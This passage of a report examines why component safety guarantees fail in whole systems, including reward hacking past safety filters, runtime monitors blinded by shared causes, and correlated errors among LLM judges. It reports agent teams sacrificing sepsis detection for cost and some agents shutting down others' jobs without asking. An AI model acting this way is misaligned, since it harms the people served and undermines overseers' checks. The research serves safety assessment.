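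*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a rise followed by a fall is inevitable for a broad class of selection methods. A larger set of human comparisons postpones the fall, but not by much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable improvement grows roughly in proportion to

√(the smaller of log M and K)

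where M is the number of comparisons that the reward model learned from and K is the square of d. Once K passes log M, more optimisation brings no further gain and may do harm. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M, but raises the achievable improvement by only about 41%. The formula fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons well.

A safety filter adds a second source of error, because the search can exploit the filter's mistakes as well as the reward model's. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) proves that if the unsafe answers that pass the filter are sufficiently more likely to get extreme scores than the safe ones, a search over enough candidates will almost certainly choose an unsafe answer. This can happen even when the filter's average error is tiny. In a simulation, 39% of candidates were safe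 and passed, 1% were unsafe and passed, and the filter blocked the rest. The unsafe answers that passed had lower true value but noisier scores. The search chose one of them 2.3% of the time with one candidate and 99.96% of the time with 8,192.

The effect was much smaller with a real language model. Wachi and colleagues collected 256 answers to each of 714 harmful requests, filtered them with the safety classifier Llama Guard and picked the remaining answer that a reward model ranked highest. Another classifier judged whether the chosen answer was safe. The share of unsafe choices rose from 9.1% with one answer to 13.4% with 256. With a different reward model, and the same answers and filter, it fell to 6.8%. So the reward model determined whether choosing from more answers increased or reduced the risk, and no test of the filter alone could have predicted this.

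*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports mixed results with simulated robots. The robot's model proposed up to 75 actions at each step, and a checker with deliberately added errors predicted their effects and picked one. On average, more search helped despite the errors. Across all 60 tasks, the share completed safely rose from 43.8% with one proposed action per step to 47.0% with 75. A perfect checker raised it to 49.8%.

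Some tasks went much worse, though. In one banana-placing task, the share of attempts that broke a safety rule rose from 40% with five proposals to 80% with 50. The researchers picked this example to show the effect, and it had only ten attempts per setting. A broader analysis provides stronger evidence. Even when the robot could choose only actions that the checker predicted to be safe, the number of unsafe choices rose from 95 with five proposals to 161 with 75. The checker had wrongly predicted that all of these actions were safe, so no stricter rule based on its predictions could have prevented them.

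Less aggressive selection can help. Khattar and colleagues improved safe completion by about four percentage points for two of their three kinds of checker error by sometimes choosing an action below the top score. A cautious selection rule in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) kept improving results as the number of candidates grew. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) presents a method that provably eliminates the problem when success is measured by how often one answer beats another. But cautious selection cannot remove unsafe answers that have already passed a filter. Wachi and colleagues' cautious method, with the better of the two reward models they tried, chose unsafe answers more often than taking the top score did (8.7% against 6.8%).

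A developer who plans to put a search behind a classifier should therefore measure the error rate on the candidates the search picks, with as many candidates as the product will use.

### From component evidence to a reliability claim

Even without a search, a classifier's error rate depends on the mix of inputs, as with the umbrellas at the school. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) describes a hypothetical classifier that recognizes 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester would measure 94% accuracy on 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% on 100 cats and 900 dogs. The correct figure for Germany, which has about four cats for every three dogs, is 90.7%.

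To get that figure, the testers need an operational profile, which describes how likely each kind of input is in a stated use. The failure probability for a random input is then

sum over all kinds of input of (share of inputs × failure rate for that kind)

Dong and colleagues apply this to classifiers by dividing the possible inputs into very small cells. They estimate how often inputs fall in each cell and how often the classifier is wrong there, and add up the results. For images, there are too many cells to check them all, so they examine a sample.

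The method needs a correct label for every cell. For cells without data, Dong and colleagues use the classifier's own most common answer, so a cell the classifier consistently gets wrong counts as correct. In their worked example, they estimate a failure probability of 0.49%, although the classifier got 1.8% of the test points wrong. If the test points followed the operational profile, the estimate was probably too low.

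Records from actual use avoid some of this guesswork. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a safety monitor in a driverless car that decides whether to intervene. Its records cover 50,000 decisions, with two false alarms and two misses. They all come from one version of the software in dry, daytime city traffic, at signalled junctions and speeds of 10 to 15 metres per second. A claim based on these records would not cover rain or higher speeds. It would also depend on the decisions being independent, which is at best approximately true for decisions made moments apart.

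The records also need to show whether each failure was a false alarm or a miss. Suppose an assessor cannot rule out that a good monitor would fail only rarely, and only through misses. One false alarm would then destroy the assessor's confidence, however many successes followed. If the records showed only that some failure had occurred, the assessor could regain confidence after enough successes. Salako and Muhammad conclude that less detailed records can make software look more reliable than it is, even to an assessor who tries to be cautious.

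Engineers also have to convert a rate per input into a rate per day or per flight. If the failure probability p is constant and failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in n inputs is

1 − (1 − p)^n

A school with 500 clips a day and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per clip has about a 39% chance of at least one false alarm on any given day. Butler and Finelli calculate that flight software processing ten inputs a second must have a failure probability of at most about 3 in 10^15 per input to meet a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights.

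The school could replace the maker's guarantee with its own. Suppose its staff check a random sample of 10,000 weapon-free clips, spread over a term, and find that the classifier flagged ten. They could claim with 95% confidence that this version of the software, at this threshold, flags at most 0.17% of weapon-free clips from this entrance during term time. Whether that rate is low enough depends on what happens after a flag, so Dong and colleagues recommend deriving the target from the accidents that the whole system must prevent.

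A similar claim about missed weapons would be much harder to support. If only one clip in a million shows a weapon, the school will have to stage its own examples, and it can't find out whether they resemble real ones by staging more. Someone bringing in a gun may also look for ways to hide it from the camera, and the miss rate on staged clips would not account for that.

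## How safe components make an unsafe system

A component's guarantee carries over to a larger system only when its assumptions hold there and the components' guarantees together imply the property people want from the whole system.

### Assume-guarantee contracts

An assume-guarantee contract pairs a component's promise with the conditions it depends on, such as the smoke detector's charged battery. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, give the simplest rule for combining contracts:

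1. One component has the property P whenever the assumption A is true.
2. The rest of the system makes A true.
3. The whole system therefore has the property P.

This rule lets engineers check each part with whatever tool suits it, without having to examine every state of the whole system. Checking them all would be infeasible for a car with a camera, because even a 1,000 by 600 pixel colour image consists of 1.8 million numbers, each with 256 possible values.

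Păsăreanu and colleagues give the example of a car that has to stop at red lights. A neural network labels the camera image, and the braking system acts on the label.

| Component | What it assumes | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | The image lies in a region that a verifier has checked | The image gets the same label as the rest of the region |
| Brakes and vehicle | The label is "red" | The car stops within three seconds |

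Engineers find the regions by grouping training images that are close together and share a label. A verifier then tries to prove that the network gives that label to every possible image within some distance of the group's centre. If the image of a red light lies in a region labelled "red", the network outputs "red", the brakes' assumption holds, and the car stops.

The proof applies only to images in the checked regions, and nothing in the car ensures that every red light produces such an image. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore propose a runtime monitor that recognizes images outside those regions and makes the car do something safe. The verifier also proves only that every image in a region gets the same label, so the claim that they all show a red light remains a hypothesis based on nearby training images.

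A car can also stop within three seconds and still enter the junction. A car that brakes evenly from 15 metres per second to a stop in three seconds travels 22.5 metres. If the light changes when the car is ten metres away, it satisfies the contract but stops in the crossing traffic. Păsăreanu and colleagues left distance out for simplicity and acknowledge that a real contract would need it.

Contracts can also be circular. The network might need a steady image, which requires smooth braking, which requires an early and correct label from the network. Proofs about circular contracts usually go step by step through time, showing that if both components have met their contracts so far, both will meet them at the next step. Without that order, the contracts may guarantee nothing. For example, if two people each promise to pay once the other has paid, neither breaks the promise by never paying.

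### ACAS Xu and the wrong property

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system that advises a drone to turn left or right, gently or sharply, or to do nothing. An early version looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was too big for certified aircraft computers. Developers therefore trained 45 small neural networks to imitate the table, which together take up less than 3 megabytes.

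Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked ten properties of these networks in *Reluplex*. One property, which held for all 42 networks they checked, was that the network never advises doing nothing when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Two properties failed. One failed on 35 networks, but this failure turned out to be acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice. The other failed on one network, which the developers planned to retrain.

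Each of the ten properties describes a single piece of advice. Whether the drone collides depends on the whole sequence of advice, because each turn changes where the drone will be when it next receives advice. Katz and colleagues left it to later work to determine whether following the advice prevents collisions.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, found that this collision-avoidance system for drones sometimes fails to prevent a near-collision. They tested it under favorable assumptions, with perfect sensors, a drone that obeys at once and another aircraft that flies straight at constant speed. They rounded positions, speeds and angles to a grid, started from every possible near-collision, and worked backwards one second at a time to check whether a flight starting outside the system's range could have led there. Within a minute they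 found such flights, and the original networks, without the rounding, failed on them too. In one case the drone was already moving out of the other aircraft's path, and the system turned it back into that path.

Random testing could easily have missed some of these cases. Bak and Tran simulated 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters between aircraft whose altitudes were converging, and at least 93 batches contained no collision. They did prove that a version with rounded inputs was safe for drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. Some of the collisions may come from the strategy in the original table rather than from the networks that imitate it, and a later version of ACAS Xu could behave differently.

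Checking a network alone can still be enough if engineers first analyse the whole system to choose which property to check. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, start from a control envelope, a rule specifying which actions are allowed in each situation. A proof from the equations of motion first establishes that any controller that stays within the envelope is safe for an unlimited time. A verifier then only has to show that the network always picks an allowed action.

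One of their examples is a car that follows another car. In a simplified version, the following car can still avoid a crash if

gap > (closing speed)² / (2 × maximum braking)

Suppose the gap is 15 metres, the closing speed is 10 metres per second, and the car can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 10 metres to brake, so it is still safe. If it coasts for one second, the gap shrinks to 5 metres and a crash becomes unavoidable. The envelope forbids coasting here because it allows an action only if the gap will still exceed the braking distance when the controller can next act.

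Teuber and colleagues applied this to networks that give a related system's advice to climb or descend. They checked the advice that followed each of eight possible previous instructions, assuming the other aircraft was in level flight. They proved the advice safe after two of the instructions, "do not climb" and "do not descend", except that they did not examine advice to do nothing. After the other six, they found thousands of unsafe regions. In one case, the advice changed from "climb" to "descend", which led to a near-collision six seconds later. When the other aircraft was also climbing or descending, the advice could be unsafe even after "do not climb" or "do not descend".

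Some current work again focuses on the component's own properties. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) combine a network with a small table of exceptions. They run the network on every point of the original table's grid, store the table's answer wherever the network's differs, and look up those stored answers in flight. In their best designs, the network handles at least 97% of the points, and the combination matches the original table at every point. This makes the system as safe as the table at those points, but separate evidence is needed to show that the table prevents collisions.

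### Ariane 5 and Therac-25

An assumption can also be true when engineers first check a component and false after they reuse it. The guidance software that Ariane 5 took over from Ariane 4 converted a number related to horizontal speed to a 16-bit integer, which can hold values up to 32,767. The programmers had not protected this step against overflow because the number could not get that large on an Ariane 4 flight. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed about five times as fast. On its first flight, in June 1996, the number overflowed less than 40 seconds after the main engine ignited. The backup guidance unit failed first, and the active unit, which ran the same software, shut down a moment later.

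The calculation served no purpose on Ariane 5 after liftoff, but the engineers had kept it because it worked. The official inquiry found that the unit's specification did not include the new rocket's trajectory, so tests against that specification could not have revealed the problem. A contract could have stated the assumption in one line, as a requirement that the number stay below 32,768. Anyone who compared that line with the planned trajectory would have seen the conflict.

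The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from the 1980s, reused software from earlier models. It could treat patients with a weak electron beam or with X-rays, which it made by firing a much stronger beam at a metal target. Its predecessor, the Therac-20, had hardware interlocks that prevented the strong beam from firing without the right equipment in place. The manufacturer left these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software. Between 1985 and 1987, the machine gave six patients massive overdoses, and some of them died.

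Users later found that one of the errors behind the Therac-25 accidents was also in the Therac-20, where it had only blown fuses because the interlocks stopped the beam. The software's good record had therefore depended partly on the interlocks. The manufacturer's safety analysis added to the problem by leaving out programming errors, on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them and that software does not wear out.

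A trained model's equivalent of the 32,767 limit is often a fact about its training data that nobody has written down. The weapon classifier's maker may not know that nearly all the training footage was filmed indoors, so a school planning to mount the cameras outside would find no mention of this limit in a specification.

### Fair classifiers that compete

In the next kind of failure, every component keeps its guarantee and every assumption is true, but the property is lost when the components are joined. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, prove this for individual fairness, the requirement that a classifier treat similar people similarly. For two people u and v, the chances of a positive decision may differ by at most the distance between them:

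|P(yes for u) − P(yes for v)| ≤ distance(u, v)

The distance depends on the task. Two people may be equally qualified for a job but have very different interests in buying furniture.

Suppose a website has room for one advertisement. A job advertiser and a furniture shop each decide whether to bid for a visitor, and the shop always pays more. A person then sees the job advertisement with probability

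(1 − chance that the shop bids) × chance that the job advertiser bids

The table uses made-up figures for two people who are equally qualified for the job.

| | Person A | Person B |
|---|---|---|
| Job advertiser bids | 80% | 80% |
| Furniture shop bids | 70% | 10% |
| Sees the job advertisement | 24% | 72% |
| Sees it if a coin toss first picks one advertiser | 40% | 40% |

Each advertiser is fair when considered alone, but B is three times as likely as A to see the job ad. Dwork and Ilvento prove that no rule for choosing between the bids avoids this in general. For any two tasks that distinguish between people at all, there are classifiers that are fair separately and unfair together. The theorem does not establish how common such classifiers are. However, they cite a study by Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker in which advertising meant to be gender-neutral reached men and women unevenly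 because other advertisers were competing harder for some groups.

The last row shows their remedy. The website picks an advertiser at random before it looks at the visitor, then asks only that advertiser. The classifiers are unchanged, and their fairness now carries over to the whole system. However, more ad spaces are left empty, rising from 6% to 25% of A's visits and from 18% to 55% of B's.

Unfairness can also come from the order in which a system uses a fair component. If an employer considers qualified applicants one at a time, gives each a 50% chance and stops at the first success, the first applicant has a 50% chance of getting the job, the second 25% and the third 12.5%. Shuffling the applicants first would restore equal chances. Dwork and Ilvento also show that unfair components can make a fair system. If one classifier accepts only applicants with surnames from A to L and another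 only those from M to Z, tossing a coin to choose between the classifiers gives every applicant a 50% chance.

### A privacy guarantee and a data filter

Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about one person from a trained model. In its simplest form, adding or removing one record can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, where a smaller ε (epsilon) means more privacy. Developers achieve something close to this by adding noise during training, and they base the amount of noise on how much a single record can influence the model.

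Many developers also clean their data first, for instance by removing near-duplicates. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) points out that one person's record can then affect whether the filter keeps several others. The training step still protects each record it receives, but if k records depend on one person, the simple guarantee weakens from e^ε to e^(kε). With ε = 1 and k = 5, the factor rises from about 2.7 to about 148.

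*Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* confirmed experimentally that the standard calculation severely underestimates how much the whole system leaks. A correct guarantee has to cover the filter and the training together. Engineers can compute one only if they know the filter is there, and they may not know if a different team cleaned the data.

### Abilities that add up

Some harmful results need several abilities at once, as with Willison's warning about agents that combine private data, content from strangers and a way to send information out. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, reduces this to its smallest case. There are two harmless abilities, u₁ and u₂, one forbidden result, f, and one rule:

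u₁ and u₂ together → f

An agent with only u₁ cannot reach f, and neither can an agent with only u₂, but the two can reach it together. Testing whether each agent can reach f on its own therefore gives correct results but misses this danger.

Spera presents this as the first formal proof of its kind for AI agents, but acknowledges that the phenomenon is not new. Logicians and computer scientists have long known of it, and security specialists have studied for decades how attackers combine harmless permissions into dangerous ones. Spera has a commercial reason to stress the problem, because he works for the company Minerva CQ and a provisional patent covers the paper's methods.

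He goes too far in concluding that checks on components can never give a formal guarantee about the whole. The first agent's contract could include the assumption that nothing it works with has u₂. Whoever joined the two agents could then see that the pair violates the contract.

His more practical proposal is to list the smallest dangerous combinations in advance. Whenever somebody adds an agent or a tool, a program checks whether the group's joint abilities now include any combination on the list. Making the list can take an impractical amount of computation for large systems, but developers need to do it only once for a given set of rules. The check depends on those rules being right, because somebody has to know that u₁ and u₂ lead to f before a program can look for them.

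Spera also analysed 900 records of AI systems using several tools and found that 42.6% included a step that needed two or more earlier results together. Such dependencies are therefore common, though this doesn't show that they are often dangerous. A 2025 experiment by Erik Jones and colleagues, cited in *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), provides better evidence of danger. It showed that a malicious user could combine two individually safe models to complete harmful tasks that neither could reliably do alone.

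### Agents that work for the same client

Srinivasan and colleagues tested whether agents with no harmful goal and no malicious user produce a worse result as a team than one agent working alone. They asked either one agent or a team of nine to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. In the team, a project manager agent divided the work among eight programmer agents. All nine ran on the same Claude model. The researchers repeated the experiment with five models, about 30 times for each arrangement.

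The agents could not meet both of their goals, so they had to choose which to give up. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. In the 100 test cases, 28 patients had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so even software that treated only 27 of the sepsis patients, the fewest needed to reach 95%, and discharged everyone else would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

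Teams sacrificed safety much more than single agents did, at least with some models. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the team's software caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's did. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation, Mythos Preview instead had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore could not have predicted a team's behaviour from tests of the single agent, or from the same team's behaviour on another task.

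The researchers suspected diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to somebody else. They had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had run the finished software on real data, noticed that it missed sick patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often than single agents. On the sepsis task, these behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents. On the recommender they accounted for only 16%, so something else must explain most of that gap. The 84% does not prove that the behaviours caused the gap on the sepsis task, because the researchers observed them and did not assign them.

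They then changed the team. The figures are percentage-point gains in the safety score over the unchanged team, averaged across all five models.

| Change | Sepsis software | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| A group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| One programmer responsible for the safety of the whole | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| A safety document from the manager | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Both the responsible programmer and the document | 31.8 | 8.5 |
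| A single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Combining a safety lead with a document worked best. In a third set of tasks, writing consulting proposals, an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command had a similar effect with Opus 4.1, the model with the clearest gap.

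A high safety score alone does not mean the software is good, because software that treats every patient would score 100%. The experiment shows that teams chose a different balance between lives and money than a single agent did. Srinivasan and colleagues treat the single agent's choice as the right one, which is reasonable for a deadly disease. They tested only Claude models.

### Agents that work for different people

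*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied teams of agents that each act for a different person but share something limited, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. It compared these teams with a coordinator, a single agent that acts for everybody, in 77 scenarios across four settings, using up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. The table gives results for Opus 5 and then Sonnet 5 in three of the settings. The clinic figure is the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without anybody else losing theirs. The other figures are the value of the completed work as a share of the best possible.

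| What the agents shared | Coordinator | Separate agents that could talk | Separate agents with the best remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | 64%, 32% | 30%, 12% | Better than the coordinator with four or eight users |
| A queue for software changes | 92%, 93% | 81%, 78% | 97%, 97% |
| A clinic's calendar | 84.3%, 74.2% | 70.5%, 65.3% | 95.3%, 91.8% |

The teams failed in different ways. When managing the computing budget, many agents never did anything. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Agents based on GPT and Qwen models shut down or shrank other people's jobs without asking between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. In the clinic, some agents had all the facts showing that a patient was urgent but still offered a later date or a place on a waiting list.

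The fourth setting was a shared food order or booking in which one person had a special request, such as a meal time that fitted a medication schedule. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the teams. The other agents nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but only 47% to 67% of requests had reached that agent's context when it placed the order. In the remaining cases, the message was still waiting, and the final order or booking honoured the request far less often. Agents also overrode one another, and in 65% to 77% of team runs, depending on the model, at least one agent made a change that went against the request.

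Because the failures differed so much, no single remedy worked everywhere. With the computing budget, adding a lead agent that ranked jobs by value helped. With the food orders, letting only a lead agent check out was no better than running the task again. Blocking the checkout until the agent had read its messages worked far better, fixing 73% of the runs that had failed with Opus 5, compared with 46% for a plain repeat. In the clinic, the best remedy was a set of instructions, the most important being to give urgent patients a same-day visit. Letting agents message each other could do harm there, since Opus 5 teams did better without messages (81.0% against 69.5%) when they could still read shared patient notes.

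The coordinator had an advantage because it saw every request. In practice, there may be nobody to appoint a coordinator, since the people involved may not know each other or may not want to share an agent. Paliskara and colleagues make the same point about lead agents.

### What remains of component assurance

Leveson and Thomas treat safety as an emergent property, one that comes from the interactions between components and not from any one of them alone. On this view, an accident is a failure of control, in which someone or something that was supposed to keep the system out of a hazardous state did not. Their method is to start with the harms, identify the hazards that lead to them, map who controls what and with what feedback, and then determine when each control action would be unsafe. An action can be unsafe because it is missing, happens at all, comes too early or too late, or lasts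 too long or not long enough.

The cases suggest that component assurance is still useful. Teuber and colleagues proved a property of a whole aircraft encounter by checking a network, and Dwork and Ilvento's coin toss preserves fairness without changing the classifiers. In both cases, the people who set the component's requirement, or the rule for joining the components, had analysed the system first. Leveson and Thomas's analysis also starts with the system and produces constraints that particular components must satisfy, so engineers need some way to check that they do.

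Their view does rule out concluding that a system must be safe because a component passed its tests. It also suggests that component assurance will be weakest where the interactions between components can't be specified exactly. A few equations of motion describe how two aircraft interact, so an engineer can write the contract exactly. No such equations describe how nine agents divide up responsibility, or what a guard does after fifty false alarms. In those cases nobody can yet derive the system's behaviour from its parts, so the people responsible have to test the whole team on the actual task.

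Analysing the system also has limits, because it depends on people imagining the relevant interactions, and nothing in the method proves that they have found them all. An analyst who did not think of ferries would have missed the hazard in the rental cars' anti-theft devices.

In the school where the weapon classifier locks the doors, even a much better classifier could lock them during a fire. A release that unlocks the doors from the inside whenever the fire alarm sounds would deal with that hazard, regardless of the classifier's accuracy. But an armed person hiding in the building could then pull the alarm to bring people out of the classrooms and into the corridors. Testing the classifier, the lock or the alarm alone would not reveal this danger.

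## How unreliable components make a safer system

A driverless car only has to recognize a stop sign in time to brake, not in every frame of video. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, measured how much difference this makes. They filmed stop signs altered to confuse the models that detect objects in camera images, then used the models' detection rates in a simulated car that also had tracking, planning and control software.

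Averaged over distances from 4 to 45 metres, the models missed the sign in between 5% and 71% of frames. The simulated car still stopped in all ten runs of each setting at 25 to 35 miles per hour, the usual speeds for such roads. The 71% is weaker evidence than the other results, because on the same measure that model missed an ordinary sign in about 66% of frames and could hardly ever detect one from more than 20 metres away. But the car also stopped in every run with three other combinations of model and sign, which had miss rates of 41% to 53%.

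The tracking software made up for the missed frames. A tracker adds an object after detecting it in several frames in a row and drops it only after several misses in a row; one common setting is four detections and six misses. If a model misses 10% of frames at random, the chance of missing six particular frames in a row is one in a million, rising to one in 64 if it misses 50%. In one case, the model still detected the sign in 90% of frames at 15 to 20 metres, just before a car travelling at 30 miles per hour has to brake.

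How many mistakes the car can tolerate depends on its other components. When Wang and colleagues tried other tracker and brake settings at 35 miles per hour, the car ran the stop sign in 18% of runs on average. It did so only with gentle braking, which takes more distance. In a similar test, the car hit a pedestrian in about 47% of runs.

Designers have to rely on the system to absorb failures in this way because they can't expect a learned component to be perfect. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) point out that engineers can sometimes argue that a conventional program may contain no faults, but failures of learned models are too easy to find to make that argument for them.

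### Redundancy, monitors and simple backups

Redundancy means having more than one component for the same job. Suppose three components each fail once in 100 uses and the system follows the majority. If they fail independently, two or more fail together about once in 3,400 uses.

When a system has only two redundant components, like the 737 MAX's two sensors, it can't settle a disagreement between them, so it needs a safe fallback. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) describes two examples. Swedish railways ran two programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red if the programs disagreed. On the Airbus A310, the system that moved the wing flaps disconnected itself after a disagreement, because the crew could land safely without it.

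Identical copies protect against random faults, such as a broken chip, but not against a design mistake that they all share, as with Ariane 5's two guidance units. According to *GURU* (2026), software faults shared by every copy are the main common-cause concern in the digital control systems of nuclear power plants. The established defence is to use different designs.

A runtime monitor watches another component in operation and can block or replace its output. The simplex arrangement combines a monitor with a backup. It has three parts, which *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes as follows:

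- a high-performance controller that comes with no guarantee of safety
- a safe controller that is simple and may do little more than stop the machine
- a monitor that decides which of the two is in charge

Engineers first used simplex to test new controllers and update software on safety-critical systems, and later in flight control and spacecraft.

Suppose a learned controller is driving the car from the earlier example, which was closing on the car ahead at 10 metres per second and needed 10 metres to brake. The safe controller only brakes. The monitor measures the gap ten times a second. Between measurements the gap shrinks by a metre, or slightly more if the learned controller accelerates. If the car can accelerate at up to 3 metres per second squared, the monitor has to hand control to the safe controller once the gap falls below about 11.6 metres. Nobody has to understand the learned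 controller, because the calculation already assumes the worst it could do before the next measurement. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) explains that the monitor can hand control back when the car is safe and stable again.

This protection depends on the monitor having an accurate measurement of the gap. If it measures the gap with the same camera and model as the learned controller, one missed car can make both fail. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) therefore recommends using different kinds of algorithms or sensors. The system also needs a safe action to fall back on, and stopping isn't an option for an aircraft in flight.

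Finally, simplex, like formal verification, requires someone to define the unsafe states, which is very hard for something like a misleading email. *GURU* applies simplex to AI agents in engineering, where a rules engine can switch from a learned agent to a validated calculation, but most office work has no such calculation.

### When one cause disables both

Suppose a component fails dangerously once in 1,000 uses, and its monitor misses one dangerous failure in 100. If the two are independent, a dangerous failure gets through once in 100,000 uses. Now suppose that 10% of the component's failures have a cause that also blinds the monitor, such as glare on a camera they share. The rate is then

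0.001 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.000109

or about one in 9,200. The table shows how the result changes with the share of failures that have such a cause.

| Failures that also blind the monitor | Monitor misses 1 in 100 of the rest | Monitor misses 1 in 1,000 of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 91,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,200 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2,000 |

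If the share is 10%, making the monitor ten times better in other respects hardly helps. Halving the share to 5% would help much more, lowering the rate to about one in 16,800. Even at 10%, though, the system is about nine times safer than with no monitor.

The share of failures with a shared cause is hard to measure because testers can learn about it only from failures. This component would fail about 100 times in 100,000 uses. The monitor would miss about two of those failures if 1% had a shared cause and about 11 if 10% did, so a long test could distinguish the two cases. However, Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that flight software needs, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak to justify treating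 it as an axiom.

### Separately written programs

In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same requirements, and the system follows the majority of their outputs. Designers hope that teams working separately will make different mistakes.

Knight and Leveson tested this with 27 students at two universities. Each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Every program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more. Of the 27 programs, 23 were right in more than 99.9% of the million tests, and six of those never failed.

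But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests, whereas independent programs with the same failure rates would have done so in about 127. In two of the tests, eight programs failed at once. The shared failures involved students at both universities, and some came from gaps in their knowledge of geometry. For example, more than one student checked whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them, but forgot that the angle could be 180 degrees as well as 0.

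*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. It used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the first 200 tests. In 429 of the million further tests, two or more programs failed, compared with about 115 expected. Many of the programs made the same mistake. They had to find the smallest circle that contains three points, but computed the circle through all three, which can be larger.

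Voting still cut the average number of failures by about two-thirds, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three that followed the majority. The worst cases improved most, with the highest number of failures falling from 10,469 to 419. However, if the programs had failed independently at the same rates, the average for groups of three would have been only about 0.3.

That experiment used a single programming problem. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covered 224 problems and found a similar pattern. Voting among five programs raised the share of completely correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30% of the gain expected from independence.

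### Language models that make the same mistakes

Developers often have one language model check another's work, which helps only if the checker makes different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked among the wrong answers at random, they would have matched a third of the time. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. Better models make fewer mistakes, but a checker may miss a larger share of them.

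An obvious remedy is to choose a checker from a different family of models. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested it with 15 open models from five families. They use a standard formula for the chance that two models both accept a false claim:

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept 1%. If ρ is 0.36, the study's average for models from the same family, both accept 4.2%. With a checker from another family, the average ρ was 0.26, which gives 3.3%. Halving both error rates while keeping ρ at 0.36 gives 2.0%. In this example, using more accurate models therefore reduces shared errors more than using models from different families.

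Mixing model families also had little measured benefit. Gorbett and colleagues used probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to judge which claims each model accepted. With one kind of probe, both models in a pair accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With another kind, the figure was slightly higher for different families (8.9%) than for the same family (8.4%).

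Larger panels have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was whatever most of 100 people had said. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent models would have been expected to do this less than once. The number of independent votes that such a panel is worth is roughly

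number of judges / (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation)

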